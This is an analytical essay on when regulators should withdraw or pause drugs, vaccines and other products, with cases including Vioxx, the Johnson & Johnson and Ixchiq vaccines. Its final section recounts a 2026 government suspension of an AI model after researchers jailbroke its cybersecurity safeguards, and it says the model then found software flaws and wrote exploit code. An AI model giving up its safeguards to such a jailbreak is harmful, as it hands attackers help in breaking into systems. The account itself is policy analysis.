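As with approval, the standard of evidence for withdrawing a product should depend on the disease and the alternatives. A regulator should want strong evidence of harm before withdrawing the only drug for a fatal illness, and much less before withdrawing a painkiller with good substitutes. But the error rates for approval do not apply to withdrawal. Unlike approval, withdrawal disrupts existing users, and a safety signal concerns a specific harm, so a flat 0.07 for side effects is unsuitable.

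Approval also reverses the burden of proof. Before approval, the company has to show that its drug works, so a strict statistical standard protects patients. Afterward, someone else has to show that the drug is dangerous, and the same standard makes it harder to withdraw. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug-safety office, complained to a Senate committee that the agency considered a drug safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not.

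Requiring a 95% probability of danger before stopping a product is right only if a wrongful stop does 19 times as much harm as a wrongful continuation. Graham's comparison is a little loose, because a statistically significant result does not make a danger 95% probable. The probability also depends on how plausible the danger was beforehand. But he was right that a standard designed to keep out useless drugs is not automatically the right one for deciding whether to withdraw a drug that may be dangerous.

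In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine new data with an earlier estimate of how likely something is. The guidance mainly concerns the conclusions researchers draw from trials about a drug's effectiveness and safety (*fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, 2026). These methods can improve an estimate of *p*, but somebody still has to decide how serious each error is. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) likens that decision to choosing how many votes a court needs to convict.

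### Blame and profit

Journalists can name the victims when a regulator approves a bad drug, but the people who die because it held back a good one are harder to identify. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says they lie in an "invisible graveyard". FEE is a free-market advocacy group, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser make much the same case. They argue that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

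The argument is weaker for withdrawals. A patient who loses a daily drug knows what she has lost and can complain, unlike most people who catch a disease because a vaccine was suspended. Fear of blame should therefore make regulators quicker to stop vaccines than daily drugs.

A regulator that withdraws a drug may also have to admit that approving it was a mistake. Graham told the senators that the FDA office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and that his own office could only try to persuade colleagues there.

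Makers have a simpler reason to delay a withdrawal, because they earn money while the product stays on sale. The diabetes drug Rezulin, which could cause fatal liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on the American market until March 2000. Graham understood that it was earning about $2 million a day during that time, or roughly $1.6 billion in total. Lawsuits give makers a reason to withdraw products sooner, and could lead a company to drop a good product that earns little.

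### Vioxx

Vioxx shows how much a maker and a regulator can overlook when a popular drug has a common side effect. Merck, an American company, designed this painkiller (rofecoxib) to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it on 21 May 1999. Graham testified that a Merck trial before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack even at a low dose, but the label did not mention heart attacks.

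In Merck's VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either high-dose Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The results arrived in March 2000. According to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, Vioxx halved the risk of stomach damage, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. If the two drugs had been equally risky, at least 20 of the 24 heart attacks would have occurred in the Vioxx group by chance in about one in 1,300 trials. The FDA had the data by June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, which gives the heart attack rates as 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen.

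Merck explained the difference by saying that naproxen protects the heart. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and a study in 2002 found that it had no effect on them. But for many patients the dispute should not have mattered, because switching 1,000 people from Vioxx to naproxen would have avoided about 4 heart attacks whether Vioxx caused them or naproxen prevented them. In the formula, Merck's explanation lowers *p* but raises *A*. It helped the case for Vioxx only for people who would otherwise have taken something other than naproxen, perhaps because naproxen hurt their stomachs.

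According to Prospect, Merck spent $160 million advertising Vioxx to American consumers and bought almost a million reprints of the VIGOR paper to give to doctors. Berman (2021) argues from Merck's internal e-mails that its scientists knew during this campaign that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks.

Vioxx's label first listed the heart risk in April 2002, but not in its "Warnings" section. Graham said this did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose. His own study took nearly three years and used the records of 1.4 million members of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, according to BioSpace's *Vioxx May Have Caused 140,000 Heart Attacks, FDA Scientist Says*. In August 2004 he reported that the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high-dose Vioxx as with Celebrex, its main competitor, and 1.5 times as high with the low dose.

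On 22 September a senior FDA manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx, because a new trial, APPROVe, had found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for 18 months. That trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result.

Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- Graham's lowest figure for the United States was nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He thought 88,000 to 139,000 more likely, with 30% to 40% of them fatal, which would mean about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.
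- *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* accepts about 100,000 American heart attacks but puts the deaths at about 10,000.
- *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, by applying the excess in APPROVe to all 80 million users. Many people took Vioxx only briefly, for instance for period pain, so this is almost certainly too high.

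BTW Media rightly cautions that such totals are extrapolations, not counts of confirmed cases, but even the low ones are large. The FDA had the VIGOR data for about 80% of the time Vioxx was on sale. If the harm built up evenly, between 22,000 and 111,000 of the American cases in Graham's estimates occurred after the agency received the data.

At the Senate hearing, Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended the company and FDA officials defended their own record, according to CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004). Merck later settled lawsuits for $4.85 billion without admitting fault. That was less than two years' sales of Vioxx, which *Failing the Public Health* puts at more than $2.5 billion a year. A reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a critical article in the *BMJ*, complained that some of Merck's critics had also worked for the people suing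 it.

Withdrawing Vioxx had economic costs. Garthwaite's *The Economic Benefits of Pharmaceutical Innovations* links it to a 0.35-percentage-point fall in the share of Americans working or looking for work, and to $19 billion in lost wages. In Norway, sickness absence rose by between 12% and 16%, according to the University of Georgia's *Workers fare worse when popular medications leave the market*. Some patients evidently found no substitute that worked as well.

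Those losses belong in the calculation as *B* − *A* + *S*. Most of the tens of millions of people who used Vioxx could have had much of the same pain relief from another drug. It is an easy mistake to count *B* alone, which credits Vioxx with all of that relief. A company with a popular product can always quote a large *B* and has little reason to mention *A*.

### Do regulators lean one way?

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs that regulators or makers withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. The delay did not shorten over six decades. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers harms of all kinds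 and reports a median of three years between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960.

A single reported death is weak evidence, so a two-year delay to find out more may be reasonable. Both studies also cover only withdrawn drugs. They leave out dangerous drugs that were never withdrawn and good drugs that stayed on sale after a false alarm, so they cannot show how often regulators make the right decision.

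Onakpoya and colleagues also found that 83% of the withdrawals rested on case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to particular patients. That hardly fits Graham's picture of an agency that demands near certainty, but the type of harm may explain the difference. A doctor may well suspect a new drug when a young patient's liver fails, but few would when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, and only a large study can show that there are more such heart attacks than expected. Regulators may therefore tend to act too late when the harm is a common illness, as with Vioxx, and sometimes too soon when it is rare and striking, as with the AstraZeneca clots, though a handful of famous cases cannot establish that pattern.

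Counting mistakes would not show whether regulators are biased either. If the threshold is 20%, a regulator should stop a product when the signal has a 25% chance of being real, even though three out of four such stops will turn out to be wrongful. A high rate of false alarms is a sign of bias only if the stops did more harm than the danger justified. To test for bias, researchers would need to record the estimates of *p*, *B*, *A*, *S* and *H* when each decision is made, including decisions to continue, and compare them with what later happened.

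### Who should estimate the benefit?

The maker usually knows most about its product and has most to gain from a high estimate of *B*. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that Merck designed, paid for and ran the Advantage trial of Vioxx, and that the published paper left out some of the deaths. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a similar omission in a trial of Celebrex, a rival painkiller. The published results showed fewer stomach ulcers after six months, but the researchers already had twelve-month results that showed no such advantage.

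Outsiders with access to the data can reach different conclusions. A 2002 analysis that included unpublished VIGOR data from the FDA's files found a significant increase in serious heart and circulatory problems. Insurers can supply evidence that does not depend on the maker, as Kaiser Permanente did, but that took three years, which is a long wait. Rival companies are better placed to judge what their own products can do, and doctors and users are better placed to judge what switching involves.

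Graham wanted a drug-safety office independent of the officials who approve drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues note that the idea is controversial, and that some experts would rather strengthen the FDA's existing monitoring. An independent office would avoid the awkwardness of reversing its own decisions. But it might undervalue a drug's benefits because nobody would credit it for them, so it should have to publish an estimate of *B* − *A* + *S* alongside its estimate of the harm.

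Some of the inputs are value judgements, such as how much pain relief is worth a given risk of a heart attack. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that an advisory board of patients, doctors, companies and others decide how much weight to give each of the two errors, while the FDA keeps the final decision. Patients have a strong claim to a say in these value judgements, but they have no special knowledge of how many heart attacks a drug causes.

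A regulator could also count only the benefits that outsiders can verify. If the maker in the earlier example withheld its data, the regulator would assume that the product is no better than the alternative. *B* − *A* would be zero, and the threshold would fall from 20% to 5%. The maker would then have a strong reason to release the data. If it still refused, though, users might lose a product that was better than the alternative.

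## Pausing to learn when the signal keeps changing

The probability that a safety signal is real changes as reports arrive and studies finish. Officials who pause a product often say they need time to investigate, but they can usually investigate while people keep using it. A signal can therefore justify either an investigation or a pause without justifying both.

### What an answer is worth

In the last section's example, a product prevents 40 deaths a month per million users and causes 100 if the signal is real. The alternative would prevent 25, but switching to it would cause 5, so stopping is better only if the signal has more than a 20% chance of being real.

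The value of information is the expected gain from learning more before making or revising a decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a regulator could learn the truth at once. People would otherwise keep using the product, so the information would change what they do only if the danger were real. Stopping would then save a net 80 lives a month, so the value of information is at most 0.10 × 80, or 8 deaths averted a month.

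Without that knowledge, a month's pause causes 20 deaths and prevents an average of 10 (0.10 × 100). So the regulator should let people use the product while it investigates.

When the chance is above 20%, the regulator should stop the product unless it learns more. Learning more is useful because it may show that the alarm was false, which would avoid the 20 deaths that stopping would cause.

| Chance that the signal is real | Better choice without an answer | Value of a certain answer (deaths averted per month) |
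|---|---|---|
| 2% | Continue | 1.6 |
| 10% | Continue | 8 |
| 20% | Either | 16 |
| 30% | Stop | 14 |
| 90% | Stop | 2 |

Real studies can give wrong results. Suppose a study detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the product is safe. If the chance of danger was 10% beforehand, a positive result raises it to 50%, and the regulator stops the product. On average, this study would avert 0.09 × 80 − 0.09 × 20, or 5.4, deaths a month. A weaker study might detect 60% of real dangers and raise a false alarm 30% of the time. A positive result would then raise the chance of danger only to 18%, still below the threshold for stopping. The regulator would keep the product in use whatever the study found, so the study wouldn't help with this decision.

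Finding out whether a product is dangerous stays useful for as long as people would have gone on using it. If the danger is real, stopping for six months saves 505 lives per million users. It prevents 600 deaths from the product, but 90 people die because the alternative works less well and 5 die because of the switch. A 10% chance of saving 505 lives saves about 50 on average, which would justify an expensive study but still not a pause.

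### When it pays to wait

In those figures, the benefit missed during a pause is lost for good, but people who miss a one-off treatment can often have it later. Take an injection that prevents 40 deaths per million people over the following years and causes 100 if a signal is real. The chance that the signal is real is again 10%, and there is no alternative treatment. Giving the injection now saves 40 − 10 = 30 lives per million on average. Suppose a month's wait would settle whether the signal is real but reduce the deaths prevented from 40 to 35. If the signal proved false, which has a 90% chance, clinics would then give the injection. Waiting would therefore save 0.9 × 35 = 31.5 lives on average, so it is better than injecting people now, even though injecting now would do more good than harm.

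A clinic can postpone an injection until next month, but it can't take one back after giving it. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". Waiting would no longer be worthwhile if it caused 7 deaths instead of 5, and delays in an epidemic often do that much harm.

In *Dangerous omissions* (2011), the health economists Karl Claxton, Susan Griffin and colleagues apply this reasoning to new treatments that a health service might fund. They argue that a service should not adopt a treatment just because it looks worthwhile on average, since adopting it can affect later research and be costly to reverse. A hospital that trains staff and buys equipment cannot get most of that money back if the treatment turns out badly. And once every patient can have the treatment, few will join a trial in which they might go without. The service may then do better to offer the treatment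 only to patients in a study. This reason for holding back no longer applies if researchers can study the treatment during general use and the service can drop it cheaply.

Once a product is in use, the health service has already spent much of the money on it, and stopping may be the step that is hard to reverse. For example, a manufacturer that closes a production line may need months to reopen it. Option value can therefore be a reason to continue using the product.

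Delayed harm can also justify a pause. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, six months of monitoring will not detect those cancers, while each month of use adds more that nobody can later prevent. The harm *H* has to include all of them. A short pause will not reveal them either, so a regulator who stops such a drug should prepare to keep it off the market for a long time.

Investigators sometimes need the product out of use. For example, inspectors may have to shut a factory to find the source of contamination. More often, a pause reduces the evidence they can collect, because a product nobody uses generates no new reports about its safety or benefits.

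### What the Johnson & Johnson pause revealed

A pause can give doctors time to learn how to treat an injury, which was one reason American officials gave for pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine in April 2021. Doctors normally treat clots with heparin, a blood thinner. But the clots after this vaccine came with a shortage of platelets and resembled a rare reaction to heparin itself, so experts feared that heparin would make them worse. See and colleagues described the first 12 American patients with such clots in the veins that drain the brain and found that 6 had initially received heparin.

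However, the agencies could have warned doctors without pausing the vaccine. Symptoms typically began one to two weeks after the injection, so doctors would usually have had about a week to read the warning before anyone vaccinated on the day it was issued fell ill. A pause could not protect the people in most immediate danger, because they had already had the injection. The pause did add publicity, which may have reached doctors who ignore official alerts.

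The estimate of the risk also became much clearer over the ten days. At the start, the CDC knew of 6 cases among about 6.8 million doses, or 0.9 per million. By the end, it had confirmed 15 cases, 3 of them fatal, among about 8 million doses. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50. The rate was about 7 per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million for older women.

This evidence came from injections given before the pause. The nine additional cases would have occurred with or without it, although some doctors might not have recognised or reported them without the publicity. On the figures available by 23 April, each million injections postponed would have caused about two cases.

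After the findings, the CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend the vaccine again for all adults, and the FDA added a warning. Because the same people could still get the vaccine, the findings were useful mostly for the decisions patients and doctors made. A woman of 30 could now choose another brand, and a doctor who saw a patient with a severe headache a week after vaccination would know what to test for.

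Later reports showed the risk was higher still. By March 2022 there were 60 confirmed cases, or about 3.2 per million doses, and 9 deaths. In May the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. By then other vaccines were plentiful, so the threshold for stopping was also much lower than in April 2021.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

Vaccine monitors may check their data every week, and each check is another chance for a harmless vaccine to look dangerous. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeat a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on accumulating data. It is 14% after 5 checks, 19% after 10 and 25% after 20. It would reach 64% after 20 independent tests, but it rises more slowly here because each check reuses data from earlier ones. If the checks never end, a false alarm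 is certain.

One solution is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and colleagues developed for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that analyses patients' records from several large American health-care organisations. An older sequential test compares the hypothesis of no extra risk with one particular alternative, such as a doubled risk. But nobody knows in advance how dangerous a vaccine might be. The newer test uses whichever level of risk best fits the data so far. If researchers expect *μ* cases without any extra risk and observe a larger number, *c*, they calculate

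*c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*).

They declare a signal the first time this exceeds a limit, which they set so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5%. If they plan to stop once the expected number of cases reaches 20, the limit is about 3.6.

Suppose researchers expect 5 cases and see 10. In a single test, that would be statistically significant, since 10 or more cases would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the formula gives 1.9, well below the limit. It gives 3.5 for 12 cases and 4.4 for 13, so researchers would raise the alarm only at 13 cases. This method reduces false alarms, but it also delays the detection of a real danger.

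The correction covers only one illness at a time. Researchers who track 20 unrelated illnesses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm on average. The correction also doesn't remove bias, such as the bias that comes from comparing vaccinated people with a group that was healthier to begin with. Wong and colleagues at the FDA used this kind of test to monitor 14 outcomes among older Americans covered by Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Four outcomes crossed the limit for Pfizer's original Covid-19 vaccine, but only one still did after further analysis.

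### A stroke signal without a pause

On 13 January 2023 the CDC and FDA announced that the Vaccine Safety Datalink had produced a safety signal for Pfizer's updated Covid-19 booster. Among about 550,000 recipients aged 65 and over, 130 had an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel, in the three weeks after vaccination, and 92 had one in the following three weeks. If the vaccine caused the difference, it caused about 38 strokes, or 1 for every 14,500 recipients.

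The agencies kept recommending the booster while they investigated. They had good reason to think the signal was probably false, because neither Medicare's much larger database nor records from other countries showed a similar increase. A comparison between two periods can also mislead if the later one happens to have unusually few strokes.

Moderna's booster was available, and a regulator could have told older people to switch to it, which weakened the case for continuing with Pfizer's. But it was the middle of winter, and some of those who missed a Pfizer appointment would have gone without a booster. If the signal had a 5% chance of being real, continuing would have caused between 3 and 4 strokes per million injections on average.

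Lu and colleagues (2024) later examined the Medicare records of 5.4 million people who had received an updated booster from either company. They found no significant increase in strokes overall. Among people who had also received a stronger type of flu vaccine on the same day, they found about 3 extra strokes per 100,000 Pfizer doses. This increase was in the fourth to sixth weeks after vaccination, whereas the original signal was in the first three. A pause would therefore probably have been a wrongful stop.

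### Why stopping and restarting need different thresholds

Even a carefully tested signal can strengthen one month and weaken the next. A regulator who reacts to every change will keep making users switch.

In the running example, continuing saves 40 − 100*p* lives a month and the alternative saves 25. If switching caused no deaths, the threshold for *p* would be 15%. Now suppose each switch causes 5 deaths, whether users are leaving the product or returning to it. Over one month, stopping is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%, and restarting only if *p* is below 10%. Between those figures, the regulator should leave things as they are, whether the product is in use or not.

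Take six months in which the estimate of *p* moves up and down, starting with the product in use:

| Month | Estimate of *p* | One threshold (15%) | Two thresholds (20% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | 14% | Restart | Stay stopped |
| 3 | 18% | Stop | Stay stopped |
| 4 | 13% | Restart | Stay stopped |
| 5 | 17% | Stop | Stay stopped |
| 6 | 8% | Restart | Restart |

With one threshold, the regulator switches six times and saves 130 lives per million users on average. With two thresholds, it switches twice and saves 147. Never stopping would save 140, so here the single threshold is worse than ignoring the signal.

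The economist Avinash Dixit analysed a similar problem in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), in which a firm pays to enter a market where the price keeps changing. In his main example, running costs are 1 per unit, entering costs 4 and the interest rate is 2.5%. A firm that expected the price to stay the same would enter above 1.10 and leave below 1. Because the price may soon move back, Dixit's firm waits to enter until the price rises above about 1.47, and stays until it falls below about 0.77.

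The gap between 10% and 20% is therefore too narrow if *p* is likely to keep changing. But a regulator can also set the thresholds too far apart. Demanding near certainty before restarting may keep a good product out of use for years, as Japan did in effect with the HPV vaccine. The gap should reflect the full burden of switching, including any lasting loss of confidence, and should be almost zero when users can stop and restart easily.

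### Ixchiq's changing restrictions

Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, is a single injection, so switching between pausing and resuming its use caused very little disruption. There was therefore little need for separate thresholds for pausing and resuming. Regulators changed their minds several times.

| Date | Decision | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | EU bars use from age 65; US agencies advise a pause from age 60 | 17 serious cases, 2 fatal |
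| July 2025 | EMA recommends lifting the EU age limit | 28 serious cases, 3 fatal |
| 6 August 2025 | FDA lifts the US age limit and strengthens the warnings | 28 serious cases |
| 22 August 2025 | FDA suspends the licence | 32 serious cases, 3 fatal |
| February 2026 | UK limits use to ages 18–59, excluding people with certain illnesses | 28 serious cases, 3 fatal |
| June 2026 | EMA limits use to people at high risk of infection | Known reactions, including meningitis in a healthy young adult |
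| October 2026 | UK withdraws the vaccine | A new review of the safety data |

All 17 cases in May were in people aged 62 to 89, according to the FDA (2025). In July, the EMA had more deaths to consider than in May but still recommended a looser rule. The European Commission made that recommendation binding on 12 September, three weeks after the FDA suspended the vaccine.

*Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, a memo by Prasad, the director of the FDA's vaccine centre, gives the fullest explanation of the suspension. By August 2025 it was clear that Ixchiq sometimes caused serious illness, because tests on five patients, one of whom died of encephalitis, had found the vaccine strain of the virus. So *p* was close to 1, and the decision depended on how often the vaccine did harm and how much illness it prevented.

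### Ixchiq's risks and benefits for travellers

Valneva estimated that about 51,400 people had received Ixchiq worldwide. Based on that estimate, serious cases were reported in 1 in 738 recipients aged 65 and over, and 1 in 4,708 younger recipients. In his memo, Prasad also considers the illness that the vaccine prevents, which the FDA's suspension letter does not do. He uses a comparison that the agency's analysts made in July for hypothetical travellers to an outbreak like the one on the French island of La Réunion in 2025.

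The first two columns of figures below come from that analysis. The last converts the reported rates to the same scale, per 100,000 doses.

| Traveller | Hospital stays prevented | Serious events assumed | Serious events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, up to 4 weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over, up to 4 weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| Under 65, 6 months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over, 6 months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

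With the assumed rates, the vaccine does more harm than good in every row. With the reported rates, it does more harm than good on short trips but more good than harm for both age groups on a six-month stay. The assumed rate for younger people is 23 times the reported one and nearly twice the assumed rate for older people. Prasad does not explain why the assumed rate is higher for younger people when the reported rate is higher for older people.

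The reported rates are probably too low, as Prasad argues, because doctors do not report every case. If they reported half, the true rates would be about 42 for younger people and 271 for older people, and the six-month benefit would disappear for both, though only narrowly for younger people. But only 21 of the 32 serious cases involved a hospital stay. If the same share applied to the assumed rate for older people, vaccinating them for a six-month trip would prevent 220 hospital stays and cause 164.

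The benefit is equally uncertain. The analysts assumed that Ixchiq was 97% effective, but no trial had tested whether it prevents chikungunya. The FDA had approved it because it produced antibodies, on the condition that Valneva complete further studies. If the vaccine were only 50% effective, it would prevent about 113 hospital stays per 100,000 older travellers on six-month trips, fewer than the serious events already reported. Prasad writes that the analysts also tried effectiveness rates from 25% to 90%, and the results generally pointed to net harm even in a year-long epidemic.

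Americans also had the option of Vimkunya, a rival vaccine that the FDA had approved in February 2025. Prasad compared Ixchiq with no vaccine, so he left out an argument in his favour. If Vimkunya is about as effective and is safer, *B* − *A* is close to zero, and even a small risk would justify stopping Ixchiq.

### Sixteen days in August

The case for stopping Ixchiq was therefore reasonable, especially for short trips. But it was nearly as strong on 6 August, when the FDA loosened its restriction, because the agency's analysts had already concluded in July that the vaccine was unlikely to have a net benefit for travellers of any age.

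Prasad relies on four further reports that his staff found on 15 August. Three concerned people aged 70 to 82. The fourth concerned a 55-year-old man who was recovering from fever, headache and sensitivity to light, which suggested meningitis or encephalitis. Prasad treats this case as further proof that younger people are at risk too. But the FDA already knew of six serious cases in people under 65, including patients aged 28, 45, 47 and 48, so this one raised the reported rate in that group by a sixth.

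A rising total can also reflect slow reporting. French doctors reported three serious cases between June and August 2025, but VIDAL's *Surveillance du vaccin IXCHIQ* notes that these were late reports involving vaccinations before 28 April. Late reports show that earlier counts were too low, but they do not mean that the danger is growing.

The vaccine centre's leadership had also changed. George Tidmarsh was acting director when staff gave their briefing on the new label on 4 August, and Prasad signed the suspension later that month. Two people can set different thresholds for the same evidence, which may explain the reversal better than the four reports do.

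A policy with two thresholds, requiring stronger evidence of safety to restart use than to continue it, would probably have prevented the change of course. The FDA had restricted the vaccine when it knew of 17 serious cases, and it lifted the restriction when it knew of 28 and had an unfavourable analysis. Under such a policy, it would have kept the age limit in place while it decided whether to go further.

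### After the American suspension

Later decisions mostly moved closer to the FDA's. *Valneva chute après le retrait de ses demandes d’autorisation pour Ixchiq aux USA* (Smirnova and Marchandon) reports that the serious case behind the FDA's hold on American trials in January 2026 involved a younger adult abroad. In February, the MHRA (2026) replaced Britain's temporary age limit with permanent rules that excluded everyone aged 60 or over and people of any age with high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. It judged that the benefits still exceeded the risks for the remaining adults at risk of infection.

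Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Anwendung des Chikungunyaimpfstoffs Ixchiq auf Personen mit hohem Infektionsrisiko beschränken* (2026) reported that the EMA's safety committee advised in June that the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq be limited to people at high risk of infection. France went further and continued to exclude everyone aged 65 and over, according to VIDAL's *Vaccin IXCHIQ*.

Britain then withdrew the vaccine. The MHRA concluded that its benefits for British travellers no longer exceeded its risks. Valneva (2026) says the decision followed a review of existing safety data rather than new adverse findings. The company had not actively distributed Ixchiq in Britain for several months because few travellers bought it. The withdrawal therefore affected few people, and the MHRA advised those who still wanted protection to consider another vaccine.

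Britain and the EU can both be right. British regulators were considering travellers, most of whom spend little time near infected mosquitoes. The EU's rules also cover residents of La Réunion, Mayotte and French Guiana, who may live through a whole outbreak. According to the American analysis, the injection prevents about six times as many hospitalisations among people who stay longer, while its risk is the same.

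Better evidence may come from Brazil, where a campaign vaccinated nearly 80,000 adults between February and October 2026, according to RTTNews' *Valneva Reports Five-Year Antibody Persistence For Chikungunya Vaccine IXCHIQ* (2026). That is more people than had received Ixchiq worldwide when the FDA suspended it. If nearly all of them were under 65, there would be about 17 serious cases at the reported rate and about 390 at the rate the American analysts assumed, a difference that should be detectable even with imperfect monitoring.

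Valneva also expects the campaign to show how well the vaccine works. The company has already found that 94% of 221 healthy adults still had antibodies above its chosen level five years after their injection. If those antibodies protect people, the American calculation understates the benefit for anyone likely to face several outbreaks, because it covers only one trip. Neither the United States nor Britain can now gather evidence of how well the vaccine works by vaccinating its own travellers.

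## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government acted against the AI model Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of evidence about how someone might misuse it, whereas people had already fallen seriously ill when the FDA suspended Ixchiq. The resulting worldwide pause of Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The government and the developer, Anthropic, never publicly agreed on how dangerous the model had been.

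### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Because attackers could use this ability to break into systems, as well as defenders to repair them, Anthropic gave Fable 5, the public version, safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

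Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about the finding, and that the government's order followed within about a day.

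On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence to supply either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

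The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) mentions reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026), a programmer who was calling Fable 5 about once a minute, recorded losing access at 9:59 that evening.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that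 the detailed terms remain undisclosed and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic called the finding narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence.

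Anthropic also argued that such a standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Nobody yet knows how to make a model that is impossible to jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, no model can stay on sale. This argument applies only if officials were using that standard. They never stated one, and they may have meant to be stricter with a model that had Mythos's abilities. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July, after a preview that the government had required, so releases did not stop.

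By 30 June Anthropic had tested its claim about other models. It reported that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. One of the eight, Kimi K2.7, is an open Chinese model, so an order to an American company could not have made it unavailable.

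Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results because it wanted its product back on sale and was preparing to offer shares to the public. It did not publish the tests or explain how much guidance it gave the weaker models, and a flaw is much easier to find once somebody knows roughly where it is. The tests also cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. They suggest that those tasks were easy, but they do not rule out a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do harder ones.

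Outside testers had got past some of the safeguards before the launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute did so within hours. Anthropic replies that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

### The government's case

David Sacks, the administration's former head of AI policy, gave its side the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak bypassed the safeguards separating the public model from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and that officials had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself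 lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Both accounts could be true, since Amodei may have refused because he thought the jailbreak trivial. If so, the dispute is about who should judge the danger. Merck's defence of Vioxx is a good reason not to leave that judgment to the maker, and a government that waited until Anthropic agreed might have waited too long. But Amazon, which raised the alarm, had interests of its own, since it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

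A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the government also took Mythos 5 away from approved organisations, which were supposed to have the abilities the jailbreak might unlock. Tom's Hardware relates that the news site Semafor cited a source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a reason to suspend Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

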